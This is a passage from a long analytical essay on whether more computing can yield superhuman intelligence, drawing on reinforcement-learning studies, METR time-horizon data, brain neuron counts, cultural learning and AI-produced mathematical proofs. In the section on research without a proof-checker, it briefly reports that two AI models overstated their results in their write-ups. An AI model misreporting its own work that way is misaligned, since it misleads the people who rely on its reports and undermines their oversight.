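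The tasks were chosen to cause errors, so the results don't show that longer reasoning is usually harmful. They do refute the idea that a fixed program must do at least as well when given more time. Hutter pointed out that some algorithms stop improving with more time, and these results show that some get worse. An operator can often avoid the damage by stopping the model earlier, if they know when to stop.

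### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then often train it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Models trained this way are much better at mathematics and programming, and in 2025 researchers began to argue about whether they had learned anything new.

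Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts the base models caught up and solved some problems that the trained ones no longer could. The paper concludes that every line of reasoning the trained models used was already present in the base models.

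Both results can be true. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the trained version solves it half the time. To be 95 percent sure of a solution, the base model needs about 3,000 attempts and the trained version needs five. Training has cut the computing needed by a factor of 600 without making any new problem solvable.

If that is all that reinforcement learning does, a skeptic can say that some of the most impressive recent progress only gave quicker access to an existing ability, rather than producing a higher one. A proponent can use the same result to say that the weaker system matched the better one once it had enough attempts, which shouldn't happen if the dog argument is right.

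Critics replied that allowing many attempts makes a base model look better than it is. The answers to some contest problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has about a 63 percent chance of getting such a problem right within 1,000 attempts. Later in 2025, Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, and by that measure the trained models kept their lead. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model for much longer, on more varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts.

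*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers an explanation consistent with both findings. Standard reinforcement learning reinforces a model's own successes, so the model learns nothing from problems so hard that every attempt fails, and these are the problems that would extend its abilities. The paper proposes a curriculum in which the model learns from problems within its reach before it trains on harder ones. It concludes that this can take a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

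Yue and colleagues seem to be right about much of the training they examined, but reinforcement learning can sometimes add skills. AlphaZero starts from random moves, which don't contain its later skill in any useful sense, and ends up playing better than any person.

### What would count as a problem that time can't solve

A useful experiment has to measure how many attempts a small, unchanging model needs to solve a problem, and how fast that number rises as problems get harder. It can't just look for problems the model would never solve, however long it ran. A language model gives almost every word some chance, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any short text, including the right answer, as would a program that typed letters at random.

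In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 performed on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50 percent chance of success on each attempt, it would have failed all six attempts on fewer than 2 percent of the tasks. This suggests that most of its failures were not bad luck, and that running it a few more times would have helped mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

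But METR normally runs each task only six times. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success would fail all six attempts more than half the time, so it might solve some of those tasks if given a hundred attempts.

A much larger version of this experiment would test the same small model on problems whose answers can be checked reliably, with ten times more computing at each stage. The results would favor skeptics if the small model's success rate stopped rising while a better model solved the remaining problems in a few attempts, particularly if the gap widened on harder problems. They would favor proponents if the small model kept catching up and needed only moderately more attempts as the problems got harder.

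Proponents could lose that contest and still be right about the indirect route, if the small model could use the same amount of computing to build a better model. A clear result also wouldn't show whether a mind above the human level is possible, because both competitors would be machines working on problems whose solutions people already know how to check.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR measures AI systems by their "time horizon". Researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The two hours refer to the person's working time, and models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

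The measure is useful here because speed alone doesn't raise it. An otherwise identical model that ran twice as fast would complete the same tasks in half the time, but its horizon would stay the same unless a time limit had held the slower model back. METR also excludes tasks that many workers could divide among themselves. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

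The horizon has grown exponentially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that it doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, every 131 days from 2023 and every 89 days from 2024. The paper estimated a horizon of about an hour for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and more than five hours for the later Claude Opus 4.5. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that take people far longer, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

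This answers Thorstad's request for an exponential measure, though the result again depends on the choice of scale, since the growth is linear if counted in doublings instead of hours. The individual figures are less certain than the trend. When METR changed its tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent under every alternative tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

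Horizons are much shorter for ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

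Tasks that need judgment show a similar gap. Newsroom America reports that, for the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are consistent with the idea that more computing can stand in for a better mind mainly where a machine can check the results.

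The main weakness of the time horizon as evidence about higher intelligence is that its unit is the time a person needs to finish a task. People have completed most of the tasks, so a longer horizon shows that a model can do more of what skilled people do. The horizon cannot measure the ability to do something that no person could do in any length of time.

### How much of the growth came from computing

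The evidence doesn't clearly separate the effect of bigger computers on longer horizons from the effect of better methods. Longer horizons would support the claim that hardware leads to better minds if they came mostly from bigger computers, but skeptics could credit the software if they came mostly from better methods.

Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers automatically. Progress did not accelerate in the same way on another measure, which this kind of training has not focused on, though data from before the change were limited. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) also attributes part of the speed-up to reinforcement learning making progress easier, an effect separate from AI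 speeding up AI research, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined.

Reinforcement learning is a method, but it also uses a great deal of computing. *METR time horizons*, a forum post about the January update, predicted that this would slow progress in 2026 or 2027. A lab that spends 1 percent of its computing on reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold by moving resources from elsewhere. Once the share is large, another tenfold increase requires much more computing in total. METR still found some capabilities improving exponentially in November, but exponential growth can continue at a slower rate, so this doesn't show whether the prediction was right.

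Research on earlier progress also finds that gains from better algorithms depended on the amount of computing. Earlier estimates implied that better algorithms had made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the main improvements in small models. Even with other improvements from the literature added, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design grew with the amount of computing, so small experiments had missed most of it.

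People had to invent the transformer, but most of its benefit appeared only on hardware that researchers in 2012 didn't have, so neither better ideas nor more computing explains the gain alone. In a comment on Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper, a reader argued that AI labs can also make up for a shortage of one ingredient with more of another, such as by using extra computing to produce training data or designing algorithms that need less of it. This substitution works only within limits, as it did in Hex. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that, for small models, algorithms had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates suggested.

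## Whether a larger brain was enough to produce human thought

Human evolution is the one known case in which a new kind of thinking appeared, so proponents and skeptics both appeal to it. If a human brain is only an ape's brain with more of the same tissue, adding hardware has already produced a higher intelligence. But if human thought also required a new brain structure, or knowledge that built up over thousands of generations, hardware was only part of the cause.

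Human evolution made the brain larger but not faster, since human neurons send signals at about the same speed as a chimpanzee's. It is therefore poor evidence about speeding up an existing mind, as in Vinge's thought experiment, where a dog gets a thousand years of thought but no extra neurons. Human evolution is better evidence about using faster hardware to run a larger mind.

### A scaled-up primate brain

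Neuroscientists used to say that the human brain had 100 billion neurons and ten times as many supporting cells. The neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent developed a quick way to check. They dissolve brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain, shake the liquid until it is uniform, and count the nuclei in a few small samples. A stain shows which nuclei come from neurons.

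The method gave an average of 86 billion neurons for the whole human brain, although Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the true figure could be between 61 and 99 billion. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected in a primate brain of its size.

Planning and reasoning depend heavily on the cerebral cortex, the folded outer part of the brain. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) lists neuron counts for the cortex of several species. The dog and bear figures come from *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (Jardim-Messeder, Lambert and colleagues, 2017).

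| Species | Brain weight | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 16.3 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,420 g | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 3.2 billion |
| Olive baboon | 152 g | 2.9 billion |
| Dog | 86 g | 0.53 billion |
| Brown bear | 315 g | 0.25 billion |

The weight of a cortex is a poor guide to how many neurons it has, because neurons differ in size. In most mammals, species with more cortical neurons also have much larger ones. By the formulas in Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, a cortex with ten times as many neurons is about 38 times as heavy in those mammals but only 12 times as heavy in primates. A primate cortex as heavy as the minke whale's would hold about 36 billion neurons.

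A person has about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee and 31 times as many as a dog. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors escaped an energy limit that still restricts the other apes. If so, apes were held back by a shortage of resources rather than a bad design, which would support the view that better hardware can produce a higher intelligence. It would also make Good's guess that doubling the cost of a human-level machine would give an ultraintelligent one seem less strange.

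But two and a half is a small factor compared with the differences in computing among Jones's Hex programs, which showed no sudden jump in ability. Either brains have a threshold that those programs lacked, or something besides the number of neurons also changed.

### Elephants and whales

Elephants and whales have heavier brains than people but do not think better, so brain weight alone cannot explain human thought. Elephants also have more neurons. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion in one African elephant, three times the human average. However, 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement. Elephants may need them to control the trunk and to process very low-pitched calls. The elephant's cortex had only a third as many neurons as a person's.

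In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has 37.2 billion neurons in its neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. They counted neurons in thin slices from ten whales, about 200 per animal, and scaled up. Their estimate is almost twice the human number, and they concluded that neuron counts can't explain why people are cleverer than whales.

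Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think such estimates are far too high. An earlier study of brain slices had estimated that the minke whale has 12.8 billion neurons. They dissolved half of a minke whale's brain instead and estimated 3.2 billion for the whole cortex. Their formula predicts about 3 billion for a short-finned pilot whale, a close relative of the species Mortensen's team studied. They attribute the earlier minke whale figure to sampling a few tiny spots in a cortex where the density of neurons varies almost fourfold.

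The lower figures are probably closer to the truth, since they come from counting an entire half of the brain and fit the pattern in dozens of other mammals. But sampling may not be the full explanation. A small sample makes an estimate less reliable, but not necessarily ten times too high, and the estimates for all ten pilot whales fell between 29 and 46 billion. The new count also comes from a single animal, and from a group that includes Herculano-Houzel, whose theory it supports. Counting one pilot whale's brain by both methods would be a better test.

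If the high count is right, an animal can have more cortical neurons than a person and still not think like one. If the low count is right, the number of cortical neurons could still explain human intelligence, but total hardware could not. Neurons may also differ as hardware between species. Minke whale neurons have fewer branches and connection points than a giraffe's, and all those in the cortex contain a protein that helps produce heat. Comparing two AI systems by their number of chips or parameters has the same weakness, because it leaves out what each chip or parameter does and how they connect.

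### Whether the human brain has a new part

The brain part most often proposed as new in humans is the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that people use for abstract thought and planning. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* reports that Herculano-Houzel's team found that it has the same share of neurons and the same relative volume in humans as in other primates. But *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites much older measurements that put it at nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. Some of the difference may come from where each researcher draws the region's border. Even on the older figures, though, people have a larger version of a part that chimpanzees also have.

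*Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* (2026) notes that primates share almost all their brain structures and cell types with mice. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, the human brain became large mainly because the fast growth of the fetal brain continues into infancy, through changes in how a few genes work, and some parts grew more than others.

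Proponents can fairly say that human thought didn't require a new component. But brains with the same parts can have very different wiring, and natural selection had millions of years to adjust the wiring as the brain grew. Similarly, someone who enlarges a neural network has to train it again. The human brain therefore suggests that a design can sometimes do much more at a larger size once something has tuned it for that size, but it doesn't show that extra hardware alone improves a mind.

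### Children and apes on the same tests

If extra neurons improved every kind of thinking equally, young children should beat apes at everything. For *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school.

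Some problems were physical, such as following a hidden reward as its container moved, choosing the larger of two amounts, or using a stick to reach something. Children and chimpanzees both got about 68 percent of these right, and orangutans got 59 percent. The chimpanzees were better than the children at using the stick and at adding quantities, while the children were better at judging causes before they acted.

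Other problems were social. Participants had to copy a solution they had just watched, use someone's gestures to find a reward, or work out what a person was trying and failing to do. The children got about 74 percent right, and both kinds of ape got between 33 and 36 percent. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people start out better than apes at learning from others, but not with more general intelligence, and that most of people's other abilities grow from this social learning.

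The measured social gap may be somewhat too large, because a human gave all the demonstrations and an ape might learn more from another ape. This is less of a problem because the apes had grown up in close contact with people. Equal scores on the physical tests also don't prove equal ability. *A cross-cultural investigation of young children's spontaneous invention of tool use behaviours* notes that children are better than chimpanzees at switching from a learned method to a more efficient one.

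Results from other animals cast doubt on whether the tests measure the effect of extra neurons. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that macaques and olive baboons did about as well as apes overall, though an olive baboon has less than half as many cortical neurons as a chimpanzee. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens, whose brains are far smaller, also matched the apes. The number of neurons may matter less than Herculano-Houzel thinks, or the tests may be too easy to show its effect. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* (2025) calls the evidence ambiguous even among primates. It adds that guppies bred for larger brains have done better on tests, but that researchers have not found a similar effect of neuron numbers in laboratory mice.

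Learning from others and thinking for oneself may also develop together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo orangutans from Sumatra, where the wild animals are sociable, with those from Borneo, where they are more solitary. The Sumatrans solved problems better, even though both groups lived in similar conditions.

### What people learn from one another

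In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed for the Arctic with two ships, a hand-picked crew and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. Franklin's men had the same brains as the Netsilik, but in about two years they failed to work out how to live there, and all of them died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the island and learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals. He and his crew survived.

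In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) use this story to argue that nobody is clever enough to invent everything they need to survive in even one habitat. They are answering Pinker and others, who emphasize people's ability to reason about causes and improvise tools. Boyd and his colleagues agree that the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but they think human success depends on knowledge that builds up over generations. People often use this knowledge without understanding why it works.

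The Polar Inuit of Greenland are a better test of intelligence than Franklin's men, who suffered from scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors remembered these tools and badly needed them, but couldn't recreate them. They went without them for about forty years, until visitors from Baffin Island brought them back.

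Culture can't be the whole explanation either. Chimpanzees and dogs that grow up among people don't become scientists, because a brain has to be able to absorb what others know. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* describes a theory in which culture and brain size drove each other in a runaway process. As useful knowledge accumulated, the benefits of a larger brain increasingly outweighed its drawbacks, and larger brains in turn added to the knowledge. This resembles Good's series of machines, except that it took a few million years and happened without a designer.

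### Machines that can copy what others know

If much of human intelligence comes from culture, that helps explain how a language model, which learns from human writing, can do so much of what educated people do without a higher kind of mind. Good results on human tasks are then weak evidence of such a mind, since the model may have learned its methods from people.

To go further, machines would have to add to the culture. They have a large advantage here, because people must teach each generation from the beginning, while a program's owner needs only minutes to copy everything it has learned and can keep a backup. At a millionfold speed-up, 22 days would give a society of machines the equivalent of all the time since humans spread out of Africa about 60,000 years ago.

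The machines would not make 60,000 years' worth of discoveries in that time. The Inuit learned which hides keep out the cold by wearing them. As Kelly argued, faster thought doesn't shorten such trials. But in mathematics and programming, the machines could build on one another's results much faster and become what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence.

But storing everyone's discoveries may not be enough. *The SocialAI school* applies Michael Tomasello's theory to artificial agents. Tomasello, a psychologist on Herrmann's team, holds that people need social abilities to learn, improve and teach their culture. If machines also need these abilities, adding more copies of a program that lacks them would help much less.

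### Whether quicker people are more intelligent

People differ in mental speed, so researchers can test whether faster people are also more intelligent. A review of 172 studies with 53,542 participants found that people with faster reactions tend to score higher on intelligence tests. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, cite this review and report a moderate link in their own data on 1,176 young adults. General intelligence had a correlation of 0.43 with one speed test and 0.25 with another, so the tests accounted for only 18 and 6 percent of the variation in intelligence, respectively.

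Speed may not be the cause of higher intelligence. Slow reactions also predict early death almost as well as smoking does, so reaction time may partly reflect general health. People who train to get faster on one kind of test don't improve on others.

On hard problems, the link between intelligence and speed reversed. The volunteers had to find the rules behind 24 increasingly difficult patterns, with no time limit. Those with higher intelligence scores reached correct answers faster on the first eight patterns but more slowly on the other sixteen. Schirner's team compared times question by question, so the high scorers weren't slower just because they got further. Lucky guesses may explain some of the difference, because the test was multiple-choice and the researchers timed only correct answers. On the hardest patterns, the low scorers' times probably included more quick guesses.

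The team also built computer models of 650 of the volunteers' brains. When activity in different regions was more synchronized, the simulated decision circuits took in more evidence before deciding, which made them slower but more accurate.

These results count against the idea that intelligence is just speed, but they don't show that a faster machine would be less useful. If the high scorers did better because they thought for longer, a faster machine could do the same thinking in less time, as long as its program keeps evaluating the evidence instead of settling on an early answer. People also differ far too little in speed to show what a millionfold increase would do.

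## Whether machines have original ideas

A language model can absorb what people have written, but that doesn't show that it can add anything. Adriana Braga and Robert Logan were sure that computers couldn't. *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* lists imagination, curiosity, intuition, wisdom and humor among the traits unique to people, though Braga and Logan admit that their choice was subjective. One of their main reasons is that a computer has no sense of self, so nothing it processes means anything to it, which is hard to check from outside. But they also predicted that people would have to tell AI systems which patterns to look for, and that AI under human guidance would always be more productive than AI working on its own. These predictions are about results, and the mathematics of 2026 bears on them.

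### A test for originality

In a fair test of whether a machine has original ideas, the result must not be in the machine's training data, and experts in the field must regard the method as new.

An episode from October 2025 shows why the training material matters. OpenAI executives announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found solutions that other people had already published. RoboRhythms' *OpenAI Cracked an 80 Year Erdos Conjecture in May 2026* (2026) reports that the mathematician Thomas Bloom called the announcement a "dramatic misrepresentation". Mathematicians have since tried to prevent such mistakes. For the first round of First Proof, a test of AI systems whose second round The Washington Post covered in 2026, they chose research questions whose answers they had found but not yet published.

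Without the requirement about method, the test would be too easy, because a small program can multiply two random hundred-digit numbers and get an answer that has never appeared in print.

A result from May 2026 was probably the first important one to meet both requirements. In 1946, Erdős asked how often the same distance can occur among *n* points in a plane and conjectured that the count grows only slightly faster than *n*. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements in which it grows considerably faster. Even OpenAI was surprised that the key ingredients came from algebraic number theory, the study of factorization in number systems larger than the ordinary one. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the proof innovative, although people substantially improved the result within weeks.

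Outsiders can't always tell where an idea came from. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, can break down. Rumors about the proof's origins were already circulating among mathematicians, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations. Such disputes would be easier to settle if companies published what they gave the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only ten of the 372 results OpenAI released on 6 October came with their prompts.

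### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of those 372 results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns long lists of equations, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some choice of values satisfies every equation, it is easy to find by guessing one unknown and working out the others from it. But if the best choice satisfies only 99 percent of the equations, the conjecture implies that even finding a choice that satisfies 1 percent is as hard as any problem in NP, when each unknown has enough possible values.

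The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for years. Her husband, Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes some of her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse*. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a way of writing a solution with so much repetition that a few random checks will expose a false one. Earlier work on such problems relied on a few well-known codes. Moshkovitz wrote that this one was neither the "long code" nor the "short code" but "some alien craziness", built by a strange recursive construction.

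People contributed the question, the general strategy of using codes and many earlier theorems, but the new code seems to have come from the model. Dor Minzer, an MIT professor and a leading expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, began hearing rumors of an AI proof on 11 September. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own.

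Moshkovitz is about as well placed as anyone to recognize an old idea in this field, so her opinion carries weight, even though she gave it within a day of the release. Along with her praise, she complained that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without help from an AI, and she suspected that a more natural code might work. But an idea can be new without being elegant, and a search that doesn't share human taste may produce strange constructions. The strangeness of this one makes it harder to argue that the model was copying people.

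### VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had made in 1979. It concerns two calculations on a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both involve multiplying together one number from each row and column, in every possible way. The permanent is the sum of all these products, while the determinant is found by adding half of them and subtracting the other half.

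A 20-by-20 grid has about 2.4 billion billion such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut, so a computer can find the determinant with a few thousand multiplications. Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent, and the proofs show that he was right. The number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size. The number of steps proved necessary is still far below the roughly 2ⁿ steps that the best known method takes for an n-by-n grid.

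Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal Claude model discovered the result, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation. This is the clearest counterexample to Braga and Logan's prediction about guidance, unless choosing the problem counts as guidance.

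Specialists disagree a little about how new the ideas are. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reported that Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the work went far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques. Aaronson's first impression, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), was that both proofs carry out a highly nontrivial "compression" and finish with diagonalization, which he called the oldest trick in the book. Turing's contrary program, which does the opposite of whatever it is predicted to do, is an example of diagonalization. Neither proof uses the large research program that Ketan Mulmuley had built to attack the problem.

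These descriptions are compatible. A proof can be novel because of the step that makes an old trick usable, as many admired human proofs are. It is more curious that two companies' models produced similar methods, which were released about four hours apart. People sometimes make the same discovery independently once the tools for it are available, but the similarity may also be a sign that the models approach problems in similar ways.

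### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly the prime numbers thin out. If each whole number *x* had a chance of 1/ln *x* of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual count is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the difference for primes up to any number *N* is always at most roughly the square root of *N*, multiplied by a slowly growing factor. For a million, the square root is 1,000 and the difference is about 130.

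On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, wrote, "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof" (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). He released it as some 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more than all the Lean code people have ever written. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day and confirmed that every step was valid.

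The mathematician Kit Yates suggested in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) that the proof could be mathematics' "Move 37". DeepMind's program AlphaGo played that move in a 2016 Go match, and experts first took it for a mistake and later admired it. The comparison fits the importance of the proof better than the idea behind it. Go players could see Move 37 on the board and work out why it was good. By contrast, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to turn the Lean proof into a readable one passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

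The most famous of the 2026 results is, for now, weak evidence about originality. The theorem is certainly new, but mathematicians can't tell whether the method is new until they know what it is. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects them to need years to extract and reconstruct the ideas. Those 17 million lines could contain a beautiful new theory, or they could be an achievement of speed and memory, a very long series of ordinary cases that no person would have had the patience to work through. Alpöge's wording also leaves it unclear how much of the plan was his.

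A commenter on Aaronson's post raised another possibility, that a person had proved the hypothesis several months earlier in about 2 percent as many pages. If that proof holds up, Claude didn't necessarily copy it, and the difference in length would suggest that it didn't. But it would show that a human had found a much shorter proof.

### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

In six OpenAI papers dated 4 December, an internal model disproved a conjecture about four-dimensional spheres. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere because two numbers specify a position on it, and a four-dimensional sphere needs four. In 1982 Michael Freedman proved that any four-dimensional space with certain basic features of a sphere can be matched to the standard four-dimensional sphere, point by point, without tearing. The conjecture was that the matching can also always be smooth, with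 no creases or sudden changes of direction.

GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function *y* = *x*³. The function pairs each value of *x* with exactly one value of *y*, continuously in both directions, but its inverse becomes infinitely steep at zero, so the pairing isn't smooth. The two lines can still be paired smoothly in a different way. To refute the conjecture, the model had to construct a space that passes Freedman's test and prove that no smooth pairing exists.

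It did this with invariants, quantities that must agree whenever two spaces match smoothly. One proof uses an invariant called a lasagna module, which records how surfaces inside the space meet the boundaries of small balls cut out of it. Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich had defined these modules in earlier papers. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026), Morrison was delighted that the proof "follows a program that I had a hand in developing". The model also gave another proof, the one with a complete Lean version, which counts monopoles, solutions of certain equations from physics.

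People contributed much of the imagination in this case. They had invented the instrument and suspected what it might detect, and the model found a space on which it works. Finding that space was hard, since specialists had the same instrument and hadn't managed it. But Morrison's own description supports a skeptic who says that the machine completed a human program.

A less famous result suggests that machines can have original ideas. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point of a network, a problem that had been open for decades. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, they wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas and that they had checked and simplified them. They used GPT-6.2 Astra, a model available to the public. Their account is unusually good testimony, because academics have strong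 reasons to claim ideas that are their own.

Together, the results make it hard to defend the claim that computers can't have original ideas in mathematics. The code in the Unique Games proof is the best example. Braga and Logan could still answer that the model had no experience of having an idea, and no theorem could refute them. But if imagination means that experience, it makes no difference to what a machine can discover, and it is no longer a reason to think machine intelligence will stay below the human level.

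### Research without a proof-checker

Outside mathematics, the evidence for originality is much weaker. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) asked two models to invent a method of training AI systems that would match one people had recently devised, which the models had not seen. Each model could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

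In their write-ups, both models also overstated what they had achieved. Two newer models did better but did not fully match the human method, although it was not new to them. Their results are therefore weak evidence about invention, but they suggest that having the idea isn't the only difficulty.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) reported a similar finding in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents two research questions that people had already studied in unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

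Both studies are small. Epoch AI used one target, and a method good enough to publish is one that worked where many others failed, so an average human researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short. Kirgis and colleagues used only two questions, and the judges had their own answers in mind. The most striking mathematical proofs also came from unreleased models, so the kind of task may not explain the whole difference. Still, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, which is consistent with the findings of the other two studies.

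### How alike the answers are

Another sign of limited imagination is that different models tend to produce the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave language models open-ended requests of the kind people make in real conversations. For one request, to write a metaphor about time, they collected 50 answers from each of 25 models. Nearly all 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver.

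Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett found the same pattern with standard creativity tests in *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025). The models' answers resembled one another much more than people's answers did, even after the researchers controlled for differences in layout.

A language model can do well on a creativity test and still be repetitive. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (2026), Antoine Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared language models with 100,000 people at naming ten words as different from one another as possible. GPT-4 scored higher than the average person, though the most creative people scored higher than every model. But the word "microscope" appeared in about 70 percent of GPT-4's lists, whereas the most common word in the human lists appeared in fewer than 2 percent. Someone who found one of GPT-4's lists imaginative would probably change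 their mind after reading ten.

If a hundred independent attempts each have a 1 percent chance of success, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one succeeds, but if they are really ten ideas with ten versions of each, the chance is under 10 percent. A data center full of identical minds may therefore be much worse at science than its size suggests, and buying more chips wouldn't fix that.

This sameness can probably be fixed in other ways. Companies train models to give answers that most users like, which may well favor the river over something stranger, and an operator can tell each copy to avoid what the others have tried. Some of these studies also used models that were old by the end of 2026. Sameness matters less where one success is enough, as it was for the mathematicians who read the Unique Games proof and didn't care how many dull attempts came before it.

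### Whether search with a checker is imagination

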